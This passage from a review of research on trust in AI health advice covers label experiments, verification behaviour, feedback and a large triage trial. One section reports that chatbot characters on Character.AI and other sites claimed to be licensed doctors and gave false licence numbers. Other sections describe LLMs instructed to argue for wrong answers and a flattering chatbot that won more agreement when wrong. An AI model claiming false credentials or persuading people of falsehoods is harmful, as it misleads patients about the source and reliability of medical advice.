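The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, with 350 people per label. They rated the replies on seven-point scales:

| Advantage of the "doctor" label (Cohen's d) | Over "AI" | Over "doctor with AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Ease of understanding | Not significant | Not significant |

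These effects are small. With a d of 0.28, a randomly chosen person from the "doctor" group would find the advice more reliable than one from the "AI" group would about 58% of the time.

The second experiment, with 1,230 British adults, showed the same pattern. Participants also reported how willing they were to follow the advice, and both labels that mentioned AI lowered their willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

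At the end, participants could save a link to the (fictitious) platform behind the replies. In the "doctor" group, 19.3% did so, compared with 18.5% in the "AI" group and 22.9% in the "doctor with AI" group. Neither AI group differed significantly from the "doctor" group. A drop as large as the one in willingness to follow the advice would have cut the share from about 19% to 12%, so the label seems to have influenced this choice less. Saving a link involves no commitment, and people may be curious about a tool even if they would hesitate to follow its advice.

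People rated advice with the third label, "doctor with AI", no higher for reliability or empathy than advice labelled "AI". That is bad news for companies that hope to win trust by having clinicians review their AI's answers. People may have assumed that the doctor did little of the work.

Doctors lose some trust when people learn that they use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a doctor. Trustworthiness averaged 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis and 3.66 when the doctor used it only for administration. Software that handles paperwork should hardly affect a diagnosis, so worries about accuracy probably can't explain the whole drop in trust. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust in and Intention to Seek Help From Health Care Professionals*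 reports an experiment in which trust was highest when the doctor said they would not use AI. Mentioning AI lowered trust regardless of people's age, education or political party.

### Why readers can prefer an AI's text and a doctor's label

In *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information through behavioral and physiological sensing* (2025), Sun, Ma and colleagues varied both the label and the real author. They took 75 health questions with answers by professionals and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. They then labelled each answer "human professional" or "AI", regardless of who had written it. Participants rated each answer on 13 statements, which the researchers averaged into a trust score from 1 to 5.

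| Average trust score | Online survey (142 people) | Laboratory (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's text, "human professional" label | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Professional's text, "AI" label | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| LLM's text, "human professional" label | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| LLM's text, "AI" label | 3.87 | 3.78 |

In both parts of the study, people trusted the LLM's text more than the professional's under either label, and trusted either text more with the human label. The first comparison measures how people respond to the writing and the second measures how they respond to the supposed author, so the same person can prefer the LLM's writing and still put more trust in a professional. Some participants said that AI answers used simpler words and were easier to follow. Others said that professionals have real experience with patients and a duty not to misinform them.

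This also explains why AI can score higher than doctors in an experiment without labels but lower in one with labels. If every label in the study had been true, the professionals would have scored higher than the LLM in the survey (4.01 against 3.87) but lower in the laboratory (3.67 against 3.78).

People could compare the professionals' answers with the LLM's more easily in the laboratory than in the survey. In the survey, each person read six answers, all by professionals or all by the LLM, and the LLM's advantage was only 0.08 points. In the laboratory, each person read six of each kind, and the advantage was 0.23 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that seeing both kinds made the difference in style more noticeable. They also suggest that the label may matter more than the real author. It did in the survey, where the label made a difference of 0.22 points, but not in the laboratory, where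 it made a difference of 0.13.

The survey's evidence that people prefer the LLM's text is weak. Sun and colleagues report a p-value of 0.024, but a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with about 70 people in each group, gives about 0.2. The laboratory result is more reliable because each person rated both kinds of text. Participants in both parts were unusually young, with more than 90% under 35.

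Two researchers had compared the LLM's answers with the professionals' answers and kept only the LLM answers they both approved. Most of these were probably sound, so higher trust in them was not necessarily overtrust.

### What gaze and bodily signals predicted

In the laboratory, Sun and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and measured their heartbeat, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and skin temperature. They trained models on these signals and tested them on people whose data had not been used in training. The best model, which used only eye movements, predicted whether a trust score was high or low with 73% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Another model used eye movements and bodily signals to predict whether a professional or the LLM had written the text, and was right 65% of the time.

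Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are the best results from 20 combinations of models and signals. Some of the eye movements also came from the part of the screen with the questionnaire. People who trusted a text less moved their eyes around more there, perhaps because they were hesitating over their ratings. A model that uses these movements is partly predicting people's ratings from how they behaved while giving them.

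No single bodily signal correlated significantly with trust. When the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, people's heartbeats were more variable and their skin was warmer, but it is unclear what this means. Sun and colleagues interpret the warmer skin as a sign of stress in one passage and of calm in another. They also tested several bodily signals without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

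### A label can shift trust without improving it

Most label experiments use only advice that the researchers consider accurate, so they can measure how much people trust the advice but not whether that trust changes with its accuracy.

They also can't show which group had the wrong level of trust. Reis and colleagues call their result a bias against AI, which suggests that the "AI" group trusted good advice too little. But the "doctor" group may have trusted it too much, given how little they knew about it. The ratings fit either explanation because they can't be compared directly with accuracy.

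If a label changes trust in right and wrong answers equally, it changes the reader's leniency but not their sensitivity. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold for trusting answers labelled "AI", and the "doctor" label lowers that threshold by 0.3. The 0.3 is a rough guess based on the label effects above, which are differences between groups, not measurements of individual thresholds.

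| | "AI" label | "Doctor" label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 100) | 69 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 31 | 42 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1 | 1 |
| Leniency, c | 0 | −0.3 |

The reader rejects ten more right answers when the label is "AI" (undertrust) and accepts eleven more wrong ones when it is "doctor" (overtrust). Researchers who tested only right answers would find the difference between 69 and 79, and might conclude that the "AI" label only does harm.

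A label could also change sensitivity. One survey participant said an "AI" label made them read more critically. If critical reading helps people find errors, the label would raise d′ as well as lower trust. Testing this requires showing people right and wrong answers under each label. Shekar and colleagues used more and less accurate answers, but too few people saw each label to settle the question.

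### Whether the penalty is shrinking

People might mind the "AI" label less as they get used to chatbots. The best test would repeat the same experiment every year with the same texts and a similar sample. Without that, the next best option is to compare different experiments that measured similar things.

In July 2025, Landrum and colleagues found that people considered the same advice more credible when it was attributed to a human nurse than to ChatGPT. The published averages and confidence intervals imply a d of about 0.3, almost the same as the 0.28 for reliability that Reis and colleagues published a year earlier. Landrum and colleagues also found that people with more AI experience rated all the sources as more competent, and that the nurse's lead was not significantly smaller among them. So there is no clear sign that the penalty for the AI label shrank during that year, although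 one study used a nurse and the other a doctor, and the questions differed. Chatbot use has grown since mid-2025, and attitudes may have changed with it.

In a German experiment reported in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) had 774 adults read a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. For half of them, a sentence below the text said that ChatGPT had written it. The label made no significant difference to how trustworthy readers found the text or whether they intended to act on it.

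But only 41.5% of the people who saw the sentence named AI as the source when asked later. If the label lowered trust by 0.28 standard deviations among those people and not at all among the rest, the average effect would be about 0.12. König and colleagues had planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.2, so they could easily have missed one of 0.12. They also compared the "AI" label with no label, and readers who see no author may not assume a doctor wrote the advice. The result is also slightly fragile, because the difference in trustworthiness was significant when the analysis included 54 people who had said their answers should not be used.

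Other experiments estimate the label's effect only on people who noticed it. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 participants from their second experiment because they named the wrong author at the end, and Landrum and colleagues removed people who couldn't identify the source. In ordinary use, a small note under a text probably has less effect on average because many people overlook it, but someone who has opened ChatGPT to ask a question already knows where the answer comes from.

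Labelling advice as AI-generated may also put people off the provider more than the advice. *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (2026) tested videos of aftercare instructions for dental patients. Disclosing that a video was AI-generated had no significant effect on people's intention to follow the instructions. However, people who knew they were watching an AI avatar were less willing to return to the same dentist than people who watched a real person (d of about 0.36). That comparison combines the effects of the disclosure and the avatar itself.

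### Chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors

A chatbot can also label itself a doctor. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose website and app, Character.AI, let users create chatbot characters and talk to them. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

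According to the complaint, the investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said it was and gave an invalid licence number.

Pennsylvania argues that Character.AI is practising medicine without a licence, and Governor Shapiro's administration announced that it was seeking a court order to stop it. Under the law it invoked, the state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. Character.AI has said that disclaimers in every chat remind users that a character is not a real person and that they should not rely on it for professional advice.

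Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by 17 April 2026, according to the complaint, which doesn't give the number of users or how many believed they were talking to a psychiatrist. Many presumably knew they weren't, since the site is for invented characters. Anyone who believed Emilie was a psychiatrist was in much the same position as the "doctor" group in a label experiment, except that no physician had checked the replies.

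Claiming a licence may matter more than claiming medical expertise. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, the licensed human nurse had an advantage over ChatGPT, but the "AI nurse" did not. A false licence number makes a chatbot's advice appear to come from someone who could lose that licence for giving bad advice.

This also happens on sites other than Character.AI. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026), a reporter from the news organisation Spotlight PA tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, choosing a ready-made doctor character or describing one where necessary. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when the reporter prompted them.

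## Habit, knowledge and missing feedback

An average trust gap can hide large differences between people. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* that the gap was smaller among people who said they depended on AI more. Using health chatbots more may not correct this, because users seldom learn whether the advice they followed was right.

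### Errors with the original text alongside

Ahmed and colleagues took five sets of hospital discharge instructions, which tell patients how to look after themselves at home, and had GPT-4o produce faithful versions of each as well as versions with critical medical details wrong in three places. The 338 participants, nearly all business or economics students, first rated six statements about their habit of using AI to make decisions and find information, which Ahmed and colleagues call learned dependency. Each student then read one original next to its AI version and rated from 1 to 5 how trustworthy the AI's information was, how accurate it was and how well prepared the AI was to handle public health data.

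The second experiment had 563 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. This time the inaccurate versions had six errors, and the dependency questionnaire had 17 statements.

Participants could find the errors without medical knowledge by comparing each version with the original, which was on the screen. The experiments therefore tested how carefully people read more than what they knew. In both, people trusted the faithful versions more, but the difference shrank as dependency rose.

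### How much the gap shrinks

Ahmed and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a person's trust from the accuracy of the text, their dependency score and characteristics such as age. It includes an interaction term, which is the change in the trust gap for each extra point of dependency:

trust gap = accuracy coefficient + interaction term × dependency score

The interaction term was −0.40 for the students and −0.46 for the online workers, so each extra point of dependency reduced the gap by a little under half a point. The accuracy coefficients differed much more, at 2.11 for the students and 0.20 for the workers, even though the workers' texts had twice as many errors.

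The two numbers probably describe different people. Researchers often centre a scale by subtracting the average score from everyone's score, so that zero stands for the average person. Without centring, zero on a scale from 1 to 5 is a score that nobody can have. Ahmed and colleagues write that they centred dependency in both experiments, but the students' result doesn't fit this. Its 95% interval is 1.34 to 2.88, about 0.8 points either side of the estimate. In a sample of 338 whose ratings typically vary by about a point, the interval for the average person should be only about 0.2 points either side. The published interval makes sense if the scores were still on the original scale and averaged about 2.5. The workers' interval, 0.12 to 0.29, is as narrow as expected with centring. The first version of the paper, submitted in April 2026, contained only the student experiment, so Ahmed and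 colleagues may have prepared the two analyses differently.

If that is what happened, the trust gaps are:

| Trust gap (points on a five-point scale) | One point below average dependency | Average dependency | One point above average dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, three errors | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Online workers, six errors | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The −0.3 probably comes from fitting a straight line to ratings near the top of the scale, although taken literally it means that highly dependent workers trusted the inaccurate texts more than the faithful ones. The coefficients imply that a typical worker's trust was about 4.3 for faithful texts and 4.1 for inaccurate ones. Trust in the faithful texts had little room to rise with dependency, so the gap would have shrunk even if dependent people were merely more lenient. The students' averages were about 3.9 and 2.8, which left more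 room.

The gap may have been small among the workers because they earned only $0.50 and had little reason to compare the texts closely. Also, two of the four statements that measured their trust were about AI tools in general, and one bad summary is not much of a reason to change an opinion of AI tools in general.

The student experiment has a different weakness. The correlation between the trust and dependency scales was 0.70, so high that Ahmed and colleagues could not show that the scales measured different things. (This figure is also hard to reconcile with their equation, in which the students' trust barely rises with dependency when both kinds of text are taken together.)

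### Whether dependency is the cause

Ahmed and colleagues measured dependency on AI but did not assign it, so the experiments don't show that dependency makes people worse at noticing errors. People who dislike reading closely may use AI for more of their reading and skip comparing the two texts.

The pattern could also come from the questionnaires themselves. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will get a high dependency score and report high trust in any text, right or wrong. Only about 1% of the workers gave the same answer throughout a scale, but that rules out only the most extreme form of this habit. A better test would be to assign some people to use AI heavily for a few months and others to avoid it, then give both groups the same texts.

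Some participants saw key passages of the AI text in bold, including all six errors in the second experiment. The bold type did not change average trust or weaken the link between dependency and the trust gap. However, average trust could have stayed the same if the bold type raised trust in faithful texts and lowered it in inaccurate ones. The published equation has no term for that possibility, so the evidence that bold type doesn't help is weaker than it appears.

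### Who checks an answer

*The Decision to Verify* directly measured whether people checked a chatbot's answers, though it used general-knowledge questions. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. They saw a chatbot's answer to each one, and three of the six answers were wrong. They could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

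Trust in chatbots helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong. For someone who was average in other respects and used the neutral of two chatbots, the published estimates imply these chances of answering correctly:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High trust (one standard deviation above average) | 84% | 11% |
| Low trust (one standard deviation below average) | 64% | 20% |

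The chatbot was right half the time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If it had been right 90% of the time, the same rates would give the trusting person 77% correct answers and the sceptical one 60%. The researchers measured trust after the six questions, although they treat it as something people already had. Some participants may have reported low trust because they had just noticed the chatbot making mistakes.

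Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended far more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a non-AI website for all six questions, and 63 never did. People with more trust in chatbots checked less. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". People checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they were no more likely to check when its answer was wrong.

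Opening ordinary websites was not associated with more correct answers either. This is probably in large part because the researchers picked questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Checking a medicine's dose against the leaflet in the box should work better. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more.

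One chatbot answered in a neutral style, and the other gave the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and compliments. When the answers were wrong, people agreed with the warm chatbot more often than with the neutral one, but only seven participants mentioned warmth when they explained how they decided what to trust.

### Knowledge of AI and of medicine

Frequent chatbot users in this experiment trusted chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33) and also knew more about them (0.41). When the chatbot was wrong, trust and knowledge had opposite effects on participants' answers. An increase of one standard deviation in chatbot literacy, measured by self-reported familiarity with seven AI-related items, raised the odds of a correct answer by about half. Literacy made no detectable difference when the chatbot was right. People with more chatbot literacy did not check significantly more often, so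 they may have been better at judging what they read.

A survey of 115 mostly young people, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), also found higher trust among frequent users and lower trust among those who said they understood how LLMs work. It did not compare trust in right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether understanding LLMs helps people tell the two apart or just makes them trust all answers less.

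Feeling knowledgeable about a subject does not reliably protect people from bad advice. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who called a topic familiar were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. That answer was often a popular misconception, so they may have recognised it.

There is little evidence on how health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, affects whether trust tracks accuracy. Denecke and Gabarron found no link between trust and health literacy, age or earlier chatbot use, but these results concern trust in general, not the difference in trust between right and wrong advice. *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, a survey in Istanbul, concludes that experiments are needed to test whether better health literacy leads to more appropriate trust.

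Among the online workers studied by Ahmed and colleagues, trust was about 0.14 points higher for each extra decade of age, but here too the analysis does not show whether older workers noticed fewer errors. Since 94% of the workers were between 21 and 40, the result provides very little evidence about pensioners, who have more illnesses to ask about.

### What a recovery reveals

People can change their trust quickly when they learn that an answer was wrong, as participants did when Warren and colleagues told them of errors. After real health advice, users usually have only the outcome to judge it by.

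Parents learn little about the accuracy of a chatbot's advice from whether their child recovers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot tells parents of feverish children to wait at home, and this advice is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that 95% of the children recover without trouble when the advice is right, and 70% when it is wrong. Even a chatbot whose reassurance was always wrong would then seem right 70% of the time. After a recovery, the chance that the advice was right rises only from 90% to 92%. If the child gets worse, it falls to 60%, so the advice was still more likely right than wrong.

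What users learn also depends on which advice they follow. A parent who takes a child to the emergency department hears from a doctor within hours whether the trip was necessary, but a parent who stays at home and sees the child recover gets no such feedback. Over time, users may therefore discover many of a chatbot's needless warnings but few of its false reassurances, and conclude that it is too cautious.

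Some health advice takes years to show its effects. Someone who changes their diet on a chatbot's recommendation won't know for a long time whether the change harmed their heart. If they do develop a heart problem, smoking, stress or family history may be just as likely a cause. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that prompt, clear feedback may be rarest where relying too much on AI is most worrying.

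### Learning with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters, using questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students first answered 30 questions. Some then discussed five of them with an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the LLM was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's most confident correct answer. Half the students learned the correct answer after each discussion.

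The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question:

| | LLM right on the first four | LLM wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the LLM less persuasive (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). With feedback, students became much warier of the LLM that had been wrong, but 21% still followed it on the fifth question.

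These students had been 95% sure of their answer on average, but 67% of them abandoned it for the answer of an LLM they had come to trust. In the same way, people could find it harder to catch the rare mistakes of a health chatbot that is nearly always right.

Some students seem to have noticed the errors without acting on them. In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the LLM had been wrong. The average was 4.0 for the LLM that had been wrong on the first four questions and 3.0 for the one that had been right. Yet on the last question the two persuaded almost the same share of students, 89% and 90%.

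Knowledge gave students some protection against false arguments. The first discussion was always about a question the student had felt sure of. Across the first two experiments, when the LLM disagreed with the student on this question, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions students were least sure of, it was about equally persuasive either way. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they will often lack this protection.

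These experiments make learning easier than ordinary use does, because an LLM that is always wrong is much easier to recognise than one that is occasionally wrong. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, about 35% of users would get only correct answers in their first ten (0.9^10), so even feedback after every answer would show them no errors. On the other hand, the LLMs in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which ordinary health chatbots don't have.

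The closest evidence on repeated health advice with feedback comes from clinicians. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians on 21 invented cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, the clinicians learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points for their decision.

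The clinicians accepted about 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. On a seven-point scale, they trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than right ones, and this gap did not clearly widen over the 21 cases. That is understandable, since learning that the advice about one patient was wrong doesn't help much in judging the advice about the next, who has a different illness. Medical knowledge may help more. In an exploratory analysis, the trust gap was 0.7 points larger among clinicians with more than ten years of experience.

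Feedback can also fail to change what people do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people whose stated belief about an AI doesn't change after feedback, those whose belief changes too little, and those whose belief changes but who still rely on the AI as before.

### Trust over repeated use

Users' trust can change as they get used to a tool, even if they get no feedback. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. Ratings of its competence rose by 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point between the first day and the last. People also became more willing to take its advice. This happened whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them.

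The researchers did not vary the quality of the advice, so the rise could be a fair response to good advice or just an effect of familiarity. About 10% of participants dropped out, and if they liked the chatbot less than those who stayed, the results are slightly too favourable. Trust can also rise within a single session. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with an LLM, trust rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, mostly among those who started with low trust.

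Programming students showed a different pattern with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), their trust was more likely to increase right after first use and to decrease after extended use. One likely reason is that programmers can run the code and see it fail, while someone who takes an unnecessary supplement for a year may feel well and credit the supplement.

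## Stated trust and what people do after a conversation

In most of the experiments so far, people rated answers to questions someone else had asked. In ordinary use, people ask the question themselves, reply to the chatbot and decide what to do, which for many means deciding whether to see a doctor at all. In a KFF poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

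A bad decision after a conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence of how much the person trusted it, because mistakes can happen at several points. The parent of the feverish child may not mention that the child has hardly urinated since noon, because they don't know it matters. The chatbot may misread "very sleepy" as a question about bedtime. It may offer three explanations, one of them right, and the parent may choose the wrong one. The parent may also choose the right one and still stay at home.

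### Three chatbots and ten scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) followed people along this whole path. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that begin at home, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers used these judgments as the reference standard.

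Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults each worked through up to two medical scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. Three groups each talked to a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose what level of care to seek, if any, and named the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

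When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right disposition about as often as these users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in at most about 48% of cases.

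Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see what the chatbots had suggested:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot names one during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Some of the loss therefore happened while people were describing the problem, and more of it happened afterwards:

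share of users who name a relevant condition = share of conversations in which the chatbot names one × share of those users who keep it

The chatbot suggested a relevant condition to 69% of people, and 34.5% named one afterward, so at most half of those who received a relevant suggestion kept it. The true share is lower if some people thought of the condition without the chatbot's help.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

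The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably slightly overstates how poorly the users did. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, even if the others were wrong, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

Even so, a more systematic user could get more out of the same chatbots. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right disposition in 57.3%. (The researchers told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, but it may not have managed to.)

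### Picking from the chatbot's list

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct. Someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would get about 34% correct, however many they picked, so users chose slightly better than chance.

The same figures give a rough estimate of sensitivity. In 100 conversations, the chatbots would suggest 221 conditions, 75 correct and 146 wrong. The users would list 133 conditions, 51 correct and 82 wrong. If every condition they listed came from the chatbot, they kept 68% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3.

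Even that estimate of d′ may be too high. Bean and colleagues also report ranges for the average number of relevant conditions people listed in each group, and the middle of those ranges is about 0.44 per response instead of 0.51. If 0.44 is right, users kept correct and wrong suggestions about equally often, and d′ is roughly zero.

Either way, this is evidence that people were poor at separating good suggestions from bad ones, and it comes from what they wrote down while completing a task rather than from a rating.

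But it doesn't measure trust. A person who trusted the chatbot completely might have forgotten one of its suggestions by the time they filled in the form, or listed only the most alarming one because they chose where to go based on it. Another might have ignored the chatbot and written down what they had suspected from the start. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back information to test the model's suggestions, yet both could have written the same list.

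After the task, participants rated their trust in LLMs, both in general and for medical purposes, and how much they had relied on each source of information. The trust ratings were about LLMs as a class, not the advice each participant had just received. The article doesn't analyse whether people with higher trust kept more of the suggestions, or whether trust was higher after good advice than after bad.

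### What people leave out

People may describe their symptoms less well because they are talking to a machine. In *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions* (2026), which Bartsch summarises for the University of Würzburg, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to imagine having a common illness and write a report of their symptoms. Some believed an AI chatbot would read the report, and others believed a physician would. The reports meant for the AI were less useful for judging how urgent the problem was.

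The study scored the reports with an LLM-based measure that physicians had validated. The illnesses were imaginary, and people in real pain may put more effort into their reports. Still, the result suggests that trust could track accuracy even if nobody could judge an answer, because people who distrust chatbots may tell them less and so get worse advice. This is speculation, since the experiment varied who people thought they were writing to, not how much they trusted the recipient.

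A chatbot can clarify a vague description by asking questions, as a doctor does, provided the user notices them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) watched people use Google prototypes to ask about their own health. In the first round, one prototype asked only questions for several turns before giving an answer, and all ten participants answered its questions. In the second round, the chatbot put its questions inside or at the end of long answers, and only one participant in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical, meant only as something to think about.

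Sayres and colleagues then had 130 people compare a redesigned chatbot, which showed its questions in a separate column, with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the ordinary version, 90% of first replies contained no question. People found the redesigned chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, but the comparison measured satisfaction, not whether the answers were right.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy in people with real symptoms. Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four either interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis or kept asking questions while updating it. Each version produced a list of up to five possible diagnoses. The researchers compared this list with the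 health care provider's diagnosis for the 1,228 people who reported one, either right after the conversation or in a follow-up two weeks later.

The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Two of them asked the standard medical history questions and included the right diagnosis in their lists in 78% of cases. The two that chose their own questions did so in 72% of cases, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the AI, although they could not ask questions of their own.

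So a chatbot that asks questions can recover much of what people leave out, but the study did not test what users did next. Even when a list of five diagnoses includes the right one, users may struggle to pick it, since people in the British trial had trouble choosing from an average of just over two.

### Whether newer models change the result

All three models in the British trial date from 2024. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI said that it had retired its model used in the trial and that the models behind ChatGPT were now significantly better at health questions. In the same article, Stanford researcher Ethan Goh points out that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented case.

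The old models already named the condition in 95% of cases when they had the full story, so better medical knowledge alone could hardly improve that. It could help more with dispositions, which they got right only 56% of the time. Newer models could also ask better questions and state more clearly which explanation is most likely, which would address the steps where most of the good advice was lost.

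One of the trial's researchers replies, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The early 2026 study of ChatGPT Health partly supports this. *CARE-Bench* cites its finding that the tool recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home.

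These figures depend a good deal on how the researchers asked their questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the work and found that more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. In some cases, forcing the model to pick a letter from A to D caused many of the failures. With natural wording, models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as an emergency in every trial.

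Neither of these studies included members of the public. They show how well a model assesses a case that a doctor has written up, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that this skips the hardest stage, when a patient first describes the problem without knowing which details matter. To test that stage, the paper uses four scripted conversations that open with misspelt, incomplete and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger only later. The scripts are more realistic than exam questions, but they don't show whether a real patient would remember the chatbot's advice or follow it. The British result is therefore out of date as a measure of the models, but it is unclear whether it is also out of date as a measure of what people do with them.

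### From trust to intentions

People who trust health advice more say they are more likely to follow it. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, asked 879 Dutch adults to imagine they had photographed a mole with an app. Each person saw four results, in which either an AI alone or an AI with a dermatologist checking remotely rated the mole high-risk or low-risk. After each one, they rated their trust from 0 to 100 and said what they would do next.

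Trust averaged 66 for the AI alone and 77 with the dermatologist. In the researchers' model, every 10 extra points of trust raised the odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice by about 35%. Once the model accounted for trust, the source of the advice made no further difference, and Swain and colleagues conclude that the dermatologist affected intentions entirely through trust. That conclusion goes a little further than the design allows, because the experiment randomly varied the source but not trust itself. People also answered the questions about trust and intention one after the other, so some may have kept their answers consistent.

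People also accepted a warning more readily than reassurance, as they did with the advice about chest discomfort in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues. When the AI alone called the mole high-risk, only 10% of people said they would put off seeing a doctor or not go at all. When it called the mole low-risk, 34% still said they would make an appointment within a week.

The experiment didn't vary whether the advice was right. Other research on trust also tends to measure what people intend to do rather than what they do. *Can users trust AI doctors?*, for example, examines whether people who find an AI honest and competent intend to follow its advice.

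### From intentions to acts

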